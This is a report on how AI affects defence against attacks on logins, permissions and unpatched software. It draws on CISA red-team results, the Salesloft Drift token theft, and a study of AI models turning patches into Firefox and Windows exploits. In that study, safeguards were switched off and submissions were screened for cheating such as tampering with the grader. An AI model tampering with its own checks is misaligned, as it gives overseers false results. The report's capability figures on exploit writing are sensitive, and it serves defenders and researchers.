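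Figures on the adoption of multi-factor authentication (MFA) come from different populations, so they do not form a trend. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) cites a 2015 study in which 6.39% of Gmail users had MFA, and a 2023 study in which about 42% of 208 websites offered it. In 2024, 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers used MFA, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*.

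Passkeys have since become common. Microsoft estimates that five billion are in use worldwide and says that 99.6% of its own users and devices have phishing-resistant logins, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Pushes Users Toward Passkeys as Password Attacks Increase*. The worldwide total does not show how many accounts are safe from phishing, because one person may have a dozen passkeys and a site that accepts a passkey may still accept the old password.

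### What AI changes

AI lets attackers send personal messages to far more people, which gives them more chances to collect passwords and codes. In the year to June 2026, 23% of the break-ins that Microsoft's response team examined began with phishing, up from 7% the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Part of this increase may come from how investigators classified the cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that the share for social engineering, a separate category, fell from 15% to 7%. The two categories together still rose from 22% to 30%.

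A language model can also keep a victim talking during the login. Codes expire quickly, and a victim who hesitates may let one lapse or begin to suspect fraud. A model can answer her doubts immediately, and can do so for many victims at once. Attackers could already relay codes automatically before they had language models, so models probably help mainly with people who would otherwise have stopped halfway.

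After a break-in, AI can search stolen data for passwords, tokens and keys. Microsoft found that AI has cut the time attackers need to find credentials from days to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In August 2025, malware called s1ngularity used AI coding tools already installed on victims' computers to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims, according to Help Net Security. Faster searches leave defenders less time to revoke stolen credentials.

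An attacker cannot produce a passkey signature without the private key. TrustedSec points out that a perfect message may persuade an employee but has no effect on the device that holds her key. Calculating the key is also impractical. For the usual 256-bit keys, the best publicly known method takes about 2^128 steps, which would take roughly ten trillion years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second.

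An AI system would need a mathematical breakthrough to shorten that calculation usefully. It is more likely to help an attacker find a flaw in the software around the key. Mythos has already found flaws in every major browser, and an attacker who controls the browser can steal sessions or misuse a login that the employee approves. Her protection then depends on how soon she installs the patch.

Attackers may be using AI less widely than these examples suggest. MalwareTech argues that most criminals have not adopted generative AI because they can buy phishing kits, stolen credentials and access to company networks from other criminals. This is one researcher's view, but Microsoft (2026) also describes the volume of AI-orchestrated activity as low. Microsoft's team of test attackers concluded that AI makes existing attack paths easier to use but does not create a new class of attack.

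### Gaps in coverage

A company's strongest login method does not protect accounts that don't have to use it. If a company requires passkeys for 980 of its 1,000 accounts, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of getting into each of the other 20, the chance of getting into at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). TrustedSec warns that most organisations have accumulated exceptions and half-finished rollouts over many years, and that AI makes it easier to keep looking for them. Exceptions for administrators matter most, and Microsoft advises giving their accounts priority for phishing-resistant MFA.

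An account that requires a passkey for one way of logging in may accept a password for another. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe an attack in which a fake page claims that passkeys are unavailable and asks for the password instead, and they rate it as easy. The attack fails if the real site no longer accepts a password alone. Older protocols create a similar gap. Some old email programs, for example, can send only a username and password, so the server cannot ask for a second proof. A company can close this gap by switching the protocol off, but it may first have to replace an old scanner or accounting program that relies on it.

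Programs use service accounts to connect to one another. A program cannot tap a phone or present a fingerprint, and these accounts often rely on a password or key that stays the same for years. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* lists them among the common gaps in multifactor authentication (MFA) coverage, and Microsoft says attackers are turning to them as people's accounts become harder to enter. Companies can issue credentials that expire within hours, replace long-lived keys automatically and restrict which machines may use them. AI agents add more accounts of this kind. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, not an employee's, and making a named person responsible for it.

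Account recovery has to work for someone who has lost the usual proof of identity, so an attacker can claim to have lost it too. If a site will reset an account through a text message or an old email address, the attacker can try that instead of getting past the passkey. Help-desk resets, identity document checks and video interviews carry the same risk. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's warning that AI now helps impostors hide the signs that used to expose them, such as forged documents, unnatural writing, accents and missing online histories. Employees can reduce the need for recovery by registering a second passkey on a spare security key and storing the key somewhere safe. With fewer genuine requests to handle, the company can make recovery slower and check each request more carefully.

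## How permissions limit what an intruder can reach

The principle of least privilege limits what attackers can do once they have logged in with a stolen password or taken over a program through a software flaw. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every user and program should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of its examples, an airline lets a reservation agent book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but not print the full passenger list. An attacker using that agent's login cannot print the list either.

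Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of accidents as much as attacks. A program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong, and investigators have fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

### What each limit removes

Separate administrator accounts keep powerful credentials away from everyday work. If an IT worker reads email and repairs servers from the same account, a successful phishing email can give an attacker control of the servers. With two accounts, the one that receives email has no special rights.

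Where administrators log in also affects what an intruder can reach. While someone is logged in to a Windows computer remotely, the computer may keep a reusable form of their password in memory, where an intruder who controls the computer can copy it. Marcus Hutchins (who writes as MalwareTech and is not the Hutchins of the Lockheed Martin paper) says IT staff commonly make the mistake of using powerful accounts to fix employees' computers remotely, and he advises companies never to use domain administrator accounts for this. Windows can also move the stored secrets to a protected area that an intruder on the computer cannot read.

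Unique local administrator passwords stop an intruder from using one computer's password on another. Each Windows computer has a local administrator account, which controls only that machine. But if a company sets up 500 computers from one template, they may all have the same local administrator password, and an intruder who gets it from one computer may be able to log in to the other 499. A Windows feature called LAPS gives each machine a different password. Companies can also block these accounts from logging in over the network.

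*CISA Identifies Areas for Cyber Hygiene Improvement After Conducting Proactive Threat Hunt* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US Coast Guard (USCG), describes the agencies' search for intruders at a critical infrastructure facility. They found no intruder, but they did find that many workstations shared local administrator credentials and that nothing restricted remote logins from those accounts.

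Network segmentation removes routes between machines. A company divides its network into parts, and firewalls allow only the connections between them that people or programs need. Most employees' computers never need to connect directly to one another, so a company can block those connections with little disruption.

Credentials that expire limit a thief just as the shorter sessions described earlier do, but they help little if the thief can also steal the replacement or needs access for only a few minutes.

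Narrow token scopes limit what a program can do with another service. A scheduling program may need to read a calendar, but it does not need to read email or delete files. If its token covers only the calendar, a thief who copies the token cannot use it to reach the user's email or files.

Dual approval, described earlier for payments, can also stop one account from completing a destructive action alone. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys. A company might require two administrators to approve deleting backups. This safeguard fails if an intruder with a domain administrator account can reset the second administrator's password and approve the deletion as that person. The backup system therefore needs accounts that the domain administrator does not control.

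### The same break-in on two networks

Suppose a company has 400 Windows computers and a web server where customers submit support requests. An attacker uses a flaw in the program that handles these requests to take control of it. The attacker can then do whatever the operating system allows that program to do.

On an open network, the program runs with full system rights. A domain administrator recently logged in to repair the server and left reusable credentials in its memory. No firewall separates the server from the company's other computers.

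On a restricted network, the program runs under an account that can open only the program's own files. Its server is in a separate segment, where the firewall lets it connect only to the database of support requests. Administrators maintain the server through an account that works on no other machine.

| The intruder can | Open network | Restricted network |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Everything on the server, then mailboxes, payroll files and shared drives across the company | The support program's files and the customers' requests |
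| Change | The server's logs and security software, any account in the domain, and files on any machine | Customers' requests and the program's own uploads |
| Reach | All 400 computers | The request database |

The attacker used the same flaw in both cases. On the open network, the break-in could lead to ransomware on every computer. On the restricted network, it is limited to a data breach, which may still be serious if customers have sent in private information. To go further, the attacker would need another flaw, a credential left in the program's files, or a mistake in the firewall rules.

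Either limit alone would help, but less than both together. If the company restricts the program's account but leaves the network open, the intruder can contact the other computers but has no credentials for them. If it segments the network but leaves the domain administrator's credentials on the server, the intruder can't use them from that server but might still use them elsewhere, such as on a remote login page that requires only a password.

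### What CISA's test attackers could and could not reach

CISA tests these limits when an organisation asks it to. A CISA red team, a group of specialists who imitate real attackers, spends about three months trying to reach the organisation's most sensitive systems.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an advisory from November 2024, describes a red-team test at a US critical infrastructure organisation. The team first sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One ran the malicious files, but security software blocked the attack. The team then got into a web server through a remote-control program, probably left over from an earlier security test.

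Excessive permissions gave the team much of its further access. The web server's account had more rights than it needed, and the team used them to take full control of the machine. The server was connected to a shared drive that held the personal folders of hundreds of users. The organisation had switched off one of the drive's default protections to accommodate a few old systems, so anyone with full control of a connected server could read every folder. The team found 61 private keys and a file containing a working password. It also gained two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers. Weak segmentation let it move from the outer network to the internal one, and it controlled the Windows domain about two weeks after getting in.

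But the team never found a path to the part of the network that held industrial devices, even from neighbouring parts. It did reach a database of readings from the devices and a screen that staff used to monitor them, and it could have altered some of the data. Segmentation seems to have protected the machinery better than the information people used to run it. The team had limited time, and an attacker with more time might have found a path.

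Strong passwords also helped, as the team tried to crack those of 115 service accounts and failed with all of them. CISA also praised the organisation for giving administrators separate accounts for routine and privileged work. Neither measure stopped the team from taking over the domain, because it could use the keys on the shared drive instead.

In a test at a different organisation in 2022, several ordinary users had administrator rights on one server. According to CISA, the red team sent phishing emails to those users, and one user opened a malicious file. The team used that person's computer to take over the server, then used credentials on the server to take over a domain controller, which checks logins for the Windows network. One site had divided its network into two parts, and only domain controllers could communicate between them. The team crossed through the domain controllers,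 which it already controlled.

In the 2022 test, a requirement for a second login factor kept the team out of one sensitive system. The test ended before the team could try to get around it or finish a promising plan to enter another sensitive system.

More recent tests had similar results. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that CISA's teams gained full control of the domain at both organisations they tested and broke into their cloud systems. One organisation learned of the break-in only when CISA told it, while the other's security staff isolated affected machines within minutes. Red teams sometimes continue by agreement after defenders catch them, as happened in the 2024 test, so these results don't prove a real attacker would have got as far against the faster defenders.

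All of these tests show that excessive permissions can turn a small break-in into control of a whole network. They do not show how common this is, because CISA tests organisations that ask to be tested.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 a thief used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies at once. The companies used Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, to talk to visitors on their websites. They had given Drift access to Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. As with the session tokens described earlier, anyone with a Drift token could use it without logging in.

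*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence staff, dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. According to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025), Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thief might have affected. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, gives the number as "hundreds", so the figure of 700 is best read as a count of possible victims.

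A smaller theft shows most clearly how a narrow scope limits an intruder. Some customers had connected Drift to their Google email accounts, and the thief used the tokens for those connections to read messages. Larsen and colleagues explain that the thief could open only the accounts a customer had specifically connected to Drift, whereas an administrator's password might have opened every mailbox at the company.

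The Salesforce tokens gave much wider access. At Cloudflare, the thief copied the text of customer support cases but no attachments. The thief also counted accounts and contacts and looked up user records, so the token probably gave access to more data than the thief chose to copy. The token still confined the theft to Salesforce, and the thief did not get into Cloudflare's own infrastructure.

Even a token that only permits reading text may lead to wider access if the text contains passwords. Cloudflare searched the stolen cases and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. Google's researchers concluded that the thief was mainly looking for credentials like these, which could give access to other systems.

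The identity company Okta was also a target but lost no data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. The thief had a valid Okta token but tried to use it from an unapproved address, so Salesforce refused it. Okta says that many online services don't offer this setting, and that setting it up in Salesforce took considerable work.

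Setting tokens to expire when a contract ends might have protected at least one company, because the thief could not have used an expired token. SpyCloud had stopped using Salesloft but still lost data, which Trend Micro interprets as a sign that nobody had cancelled its token when the contract ended.

Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and copied the support cases on the morning of 17 August, about four and a half days later. Had Cloudflare been replacing secrets weekly then, there would have been about a 65% chance (4.54 ÷ 7) that it replaced the stolen token in between. But the copying took just over three minutes, so a thief who expected the token to expire could have skipped most of the preparation. Replacement also fails if the thief can steal the new token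 from the same place.

Similar thefts followed within months. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes how attackers began stealing Salesforce tokens through another business application, Gainsight, in late October 2025. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again lost no data.

### Why speed does not defeat a structural limit

Attacks moved at "machine speed" long before generative AI, according to MalwareTech's reply to security companies, which often warn that AI lets attackers move this fast. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program, doubled every 8.5 seconds.

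He first argues that any defence that depends on noticing an intruder can be too slow. Someone has to read the alert, decide that it is real, and lock the right accounts and machines before the intruder moves on. If that takes 30 minutes, even an instant alert comes too late to stop an intruder who moves on after 29 minutes. That was the average time in CrowdStrike's 2025 figures, and the fastest case took 27 seconds.

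Limits that are already in place work without defenders having to act faster than the intruder. However fast intruders move, they cannot copy an administrator's password from a computer that never held it, use a local password on a machine it doesn't work on, or make a connection that the firewall blocks. MalwareTech concludes that companies should put these limits first and treat their security staff as the last line of defence. For alerts that almost always mean an attack, he recommends automatically isolating the machine and locking the credentials, which needs no AI.

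TrustedSec similarly argues that a model may find a clever way to use a machine, but neither better reasoning nor a better prompt will create a route from that machine to another network segment if none exists. The consultancy also argues that the value of a software flaw depends on whether an attacker can reach it. Anyone can reach a serious flaw in a program on the public internet, but the same flaw on an internal server is useful only to someone who already has a foothold, a route to the server and perhaps a particular kind of account.

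Both arguments hold when limits work as intended, but they are weaker for real networks, where some limits have gaps. Both essays acknowledge this. MalwareTech writes that many networks are full of accounts with too many privileges, passwords stored in files, and local administrator passwords that every machine shares. TrustedSec's warning about exceptions and half-finished rollouts applies here too.

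### Excessive permissions and faster searches

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used their own tests and investigations to compile the ten most common configuration mistakes in large organisations. The list includes a lack of network segmentation and poor separation between user and administrator privileges. The agencies see many networks, but mostly those whose owners have asked for a test or suffered an attack.

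Saltzer and Schroeder's paper helps explain why excess permissions last. An employee with too few permissions cannot do her job, so she complains and someone fixes the problem, but nobody complains about having too many. The paper therefore recommends starting with no access and adding only what each person needs, so that a mistake is likely to block someone and be noticed quickly.

AI could help attackers find these mistakes before anyone corrects them. TrustedSec argues, from experience rather than measurement, that AI's main advantage is that it can keep testing routes with little effort long after a human attacker would have given up. The essay's main example is a researcher who used AI agents to find a serious flaw in the source code of WordPress, a program for running websites. Searching a company's network is different from searching code that anyone can download, because each attempt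 on a network may set off an alarm. Microsoft's finding that AI has cut the search for credentials from days to minutes is more relevant, though it doesn't cover mapping what each account can do.

A simple model shows when a faster search matters. Suppose a network has N permission settings, k of them contain a mistake that an intruder could use, and the intruder checks m at random before someone intervenes. The chance of finding at least one mistake is roughly:

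P(find) = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

The table uses invented figures for a network with 10,000 settings.

| Usable mistakes | Intruder checks 200 settings | Intruder checks 4,000 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 92% |
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the permissions contain no mistakes an intruder can use, searching faster doesn't help, as MalwareTech and TrustedSec argue. If they contain five, an intruder who checks 20 times as many settings is likely to succeed. Fixing four of the five cuts the slower intruder's chance of success by about eight percentage points, from 10% to 2%, and the faster intruder's by about 52 points. If AI does speed up these searches, it makes least privilege more valuable, but it also makes leaving some mistakes unfixed more dangerous.

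Real intruders look first where mistakes are common rather than searching at random, so they may need far fewer than 4,000 checks. A fast search is easier to notice if someone is watching. In CISA's 2024 test, the red team copied detailed information about the organisation's users, computers and permissions from a domain controller, and the organisation had no alert for unusual requests of that kind.

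Defenders can search for the same mistakes more easily, because they can read the settings directly and don't need to hide. MalwareTech suggests giving a test team an ordinary employee's login and computer, then closing every route the team finds to something valuable. AI could speed up this work too.

Finding a mistake is often easier than getting approval to fix it. Removing an account's extra rights may stop an old program from working, and the person who depends on that program will object at once, while the benefit is protection from an attack that may never come. At the organisation in CISA's 2024 test, the security team had warned managers about outdated software on one of its web servers, and the managers had accepted the risk.

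## The race between patches and exploits

Outdated software, like that on the web server in CISA's 2024 test, becomes more dangerous when its maker publishes a fix and the owner doesn't install it. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. Attackers used to spend much of that time writing an exploit, which gave defenders a few weeks to install the patch. AI models can now write some exploits within hours, while many organisations still take weeks to patch.

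### Why a patch also helps attackers

A patch protects the systems that install it, but it also shows attackers where to find the flaw in unpatched systems. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name but never checks the name's length, so a longer name overwrites other data. The patch adds a length check. Anyone who compares the old and new code can see the check and infer that the old version mishandles long names. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing.

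After finding the changed code, an attacker must still work out what input reaches the flaw and write a proof of concept. This is code that triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash, but does not give the attacker control. Turning the crash into an exploit is usually harder, because modern software has protections that stop most memory errors from doing anything worse than causing a crash.

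Developing an exploit for an N-day used to take experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic of its own models, notes that the WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

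Developers of open-source software may add a fix to the public code before they release the new version, which lets attackers read the fix before ordinary users can install it. For the Firefox patches in Anthropic's study, the median gap was 19 days. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recently began releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, this cuts the average wait for the next update from about 15 days to about three and a half.

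### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues gave recent patches to Anthropic's models and measured how often the models turned them into exploits. They switched off the safeguards on the public models and also tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

The first test used 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript from web pages. For each patch, the model received the code changes, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the maintainers' test of the fix, which could have revealed how to trigger the flaw. They also withheld the security advisory and the original bug report. The model worked in an isolated environment with no internet access.

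An automatic grader ran each proof of concept on both copies and accepted it only if it crashed the old one but not the new one. This ruled out crashes from unrelated bugs. A full exploit also had to work only on the old copy, and it had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach. Reading the secret proved that the attacker could run code of their choosing.

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft published the patches in January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the model received the old and new compiled files, a partial reconstruction of the old code, a comparison of the two versions and Microsoft's advisory. It could run its attempts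 on a test machine as an ordinary user.

To check the results, the researchers rebuilt each submission and ran it as an ordinary user on a fresh machine. A proof of concept had to crash Windows, and a full exploit had to give the ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, an account with full control of the machine. A language model then reran the submissions and looked for cheating, such as tampering with the grader.

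| Result | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Proofs of concept, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Proofs of concept, Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Time to Mythos Preview's first proof of concept | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to all of its proofs of concept | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Full exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Full exploits, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

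Opus 4.8, the best public model in the test, came close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but was far behind at gaining control. A test that counted only crashes would have missed most of the difference between them. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In a Firefox crash test repeated 50 times for each of 18 flaws, it caused a crash every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

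Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Each exploit's time is for the fastest of three attempts at that flaw, measured from the start of that attempt, so an attacker would have to work on all the flaws in parallel to match these times.

The Windows proofs of concept cost about $2,200 in total at Anthropic's prices for using the model, or about $120 each. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. These costs are low compared with paying an expert for weeks of work.

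In its advisories, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. A company that postpones patches because of these ratings may therefore be relying on estimates of which flaws human experts would find worth exploiting.

### What the test leaves out

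In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the model produced working exploits for eight of the 21 Windows patches (38%). One working exploit may be enough for an attacker, but the results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon.

The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine outside the full browser. A real browser confines the engine to a restricted process, so an attacker who controls the engine usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws were all local, so an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine to use them. An attacker might combine a browser flaw with a Windows flaw, but the researchers did not test this. They also didn't ask the models to find targets, deliver an exploit or avoid detection.

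The researchers set up the test machines to reveal memory errors immediately, which made crashes easier to find. This is a minor objection, since attackers can do the same on their own machines. A more serious one is that Anthropic chose the patches, ran the tests and sells the models, so independent replication would make the results more convincing.

In other ways the study may understate the danger. The models had simple tools and a fixed budget. A skilled attacker could give them better tools and a larger budget, or step in when they got stuck. Anthropic has since developed newer models, including Mythos 5, which AISI was testing in July 2026.

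### How quickly organisations patch

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has the largest set of figures on how long patching takes. It covers flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue at more than 13,000 organisations. These organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They left 16% entirely unfixed and fixed the rest on only some of the affected machines. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

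That median measures how long an organisation takes to patch its last affected machine, and most machines get the patch sooner. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains the figures for individual machines, which came from Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys. Of the cases in 2025 where a machine was known to have a flaw listed by CISA, 35% were still open 28 days after the listing, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely.

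Slower patching may have contributed to the change in how intruders get in. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year, while the share that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%. Part of that fall occurred because Verizon began counting pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story, as a separate way in. Otherwise, the share for credential abuse would have been 16%. Credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method Verizon compared.

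The breach figures cannot show the effect of Mythos-class models, because they cover incidents only up to 31 October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, acknowledges that the data predate the latest models. It also claims that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but gives no measurement for this.

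### The arithmetic of the patch gap

The benefit an attacker gets from a faster exploit depends on how quickly the targets patch. Let N be the number of vulnerable systems when the fix becomes public, U(t) the share still unpatched t days later, and s the day on which an exploit is ready. Then:

Systems the exploit can reach = N × U(s)

In two idealised groups of systems, a constant share of the unpatched systems installs the patch each day, and U(t) is the share still unpatched after t days. In the slow group, half the remaining systems install the patch every 43 days, so U(t) = 0.5^(t/43). In the fast group, 90% install it by day 7, so U(t) = 0.1^(t/7).

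| Exploit ready after | Slow group still unpatched | Fast group still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 62% | 0.005% |
| 7 days | 89% | 10% |
| 1 day | 98% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 99% |

Suppose AI cuts the time to write an exploit from 30 days to one hour. With 10,000 computers in each group, the number an attacker can reach in the slow group rises about 1.6 times, from about 6,200 to nearly all of them. In the fast group, it rises about 19,000 times, from an average of half a computer to about 9,900. Fast patchers therefore lose most of the protection they got from slow exploit writing, which had done little to protect slow patchers.

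Patching quickly is still worthwhile, because an attacker also needs time to find targets and deliver the exploit. The average system stays unpatched for 62 days in the slow group and three days in the fast group. If an exploit is ready after one hour but attackers need five days to reach their targets, 92% of the slow group is still vulnerable when they arrive, compared with 19% of the fast group.

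Neither curve matches real systems exactly. The slow curve leaves 64% of systems unpatched at day 28, against 35% in the Qualys data, because it uses the time an organisation takes to finish patching as the half-life for individual machines. But after about five months it falls below 9%, where the real figure seems to level off.

The fast curve is roughly based on Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies. According to Xiao and colleagues, Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and doesn't force them to restart until day 11. Some devices will therefore finish installing the patch later than the curve assumes. The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any device on this schedule received the patch.

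How quickly someone writes an exploit hardly matters for machines that stay unpatched for years. Verizon looked at 991 listed flaws that attackers had exploited in the past 12 months. Nearly half showed activity on an average of 96% of days. Of these, 80% had entered the public register of flaws before 2024, so the owners of affected machines had already had about two years or more to patch them.

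### Why patches wait

A patch can break something that worked before, so a company may first install it on a few computers to check that programs such as its accounting software still run, then install it on the rest in stages. This limits the damage from a faulty patch but leaves most computers vulnerable to the original flaw in the meantime.

Many patches also need a restart, and some machines can rarely stop. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance windows or must keep running. If a factory stops its machines for maintenance once every 90 days, a patch released on a random day waits 45 days on average.

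It may also be unclear who should install the patch. The security team may find the flaw on a server that the sales department owns and an outside supplier maintains. Someone then has to identify the right person, explain the risk and get approval for the work.

Some devices never get a patch because the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting them. On others, only the manufacturer can change the built-in software. The owner can then replace the device or isolate it from the rest of the network, as described in the previous section.

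Even organisations that handle all this well face a growing number of patches. The median organisation had 16 of CISA's listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. In the Qualys data, instances of listed flaws on machines rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, although the number of organisations changed little. Abbasi says that organisations fixed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year but still fell behind. In IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, says that advice to patch faster is no longer an argument because doing so is "impossible".

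Verizon suggests that there may be a natural limit on how fast organisations can patch. In every year of the data, between 60% and 70% of cases were still open after seven days, despite better tools and more pressure from regulators. Abbasi, of Qualys, links the limit to human review, scheduled maintenance and approval steps, and argues for automatic fixes. Qualys has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Firefox's automatic updates and the Autopatch schedule also suggest that ordinary computers can update much faster when nobody has to approve each patch. Automation would help less with equipment that can only restart at scheduled times, such as some medical scanners.

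### Choosing which flaws to fix first

An organisation that cannot fix everything can start with the flaws attackers are most likely to use. Grimes (2026), in *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock*, a post for the security company KnowBe4, says that fewer than 2% of publicly known flaws are ever exploited. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws listed 1,526 in February 2026. The US national database already held more than 160,000 flaws in 2021, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that established the catalogue. Patching the catalogued flaws first is a much smaller task, but CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has exploited it.

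Careful organisations therefore also patch flaws they expect attackers to use. In 2025 the organisations in the Qualys data fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024. The total number of cases grew faster, so the share fixed in advance fell from 17% to 12%.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), the best-known exploit-prediction score, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Suppose a team has time for only one of two patches, which would protect equally important systems. One flaw has a 20% chance of being exploited and the other has a 0.1% chance. Even if exploiting the second flaw would do ten times as much damage to each system, patching the first would prevent 20 times as much expected harm (0.20 × 1 = 0.20, compared with 0.001 × 10 = 0.01).

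Recent activity also helps predict whether a flaw will be exploited. Verizon and the security company Empirical Security studied about 1,000 flaws over six years and found that the chance of renewed exploitation fell by roughly half once a flaw had been quiet for 30 days. It halved again at 90 days and at about nine months. Verizon suggests this is because attackers can maintain only so many exploits at once. If AI makes exploits easier to write and maintain, attackers may return to old flaws more often, and scores that rely on past behaviour would become less accurate.

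CISA's *BOD 26-04*, a directive issued on 10 June 2026, requires US federal agencies to fix flaws by set deadlines. It cites the possibility that AI will leave defenders less time to react. Each deadline depends on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is reachable from the public internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether the exploit gives them partial or total control. The deadlines below come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide by CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

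| System and flaw | In catalogue, partial control | In catalogue, total control | Not in catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the internet, automatable | 3 days | 3 days and a search for intruders | 14 days | 3 days |
| Exposed, not automatable | 14 days | 3 days and a search for intruders | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days and a search for intruders | 60 days | 60 days |
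| Not exposed, not automatable | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

A flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate the first four stages of the Lockheed Martin kill chain, from researching the target to triggering the exploit. Better AI models could therefore shorten a patching deadline even if the flaw itself stays the same. If a model made it possible to automate these stages for an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed system, the deadline would fall from 14 days to three.

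The search for intruders matters because patching does not remove an attacker who is already inside. If an exploit is ready after 12 hours and an agency installs the patch on day 3, attackers have two and a half days to get in. Agencies make time for the shorter deadlines partly by deferring other work, since a flaw that is unlisted, unexposed and hard to exploit automatically can wait for the next major upgrade.

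The new deadlines are not yet binding. Garrity says in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that agencies must meet them within 180 days of the directive, by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for its matching rules.

Agencies may also lack the information they need to set the right deadline. The directive says that CISA publishes ratings for automation and technical impact for every flaw in the public register, whether or not attackers have exploited it, but according to Garrity, only 45.8% have them. His company, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings, so it benefits from drawing attention to the gap. An agency would have to assess an unrated flaw itself to know whether the deadline was three days or 60.

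### Do attackers really need only 20 hours?

The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation is a poor basis for a patching deadline because it can change sign within a year. Discussions of AI and patching sometimes put it at 20 hours, which would make a three-day deadline look too long. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks this time, has produced averages above and below that figure. Tom's Hardware gives the site's 2026 average as just over a day, compared with nearly a year in 2021. *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, August 2026) puts the 2026 average at minus 23 hours.

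The average time to exploit can be negative because the data include zero-days that attackers exploited before disclosure. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its disclosure and another 32 days after, the average is one day, even though defenders had no warning of the first flaw and about a month to patch the second.

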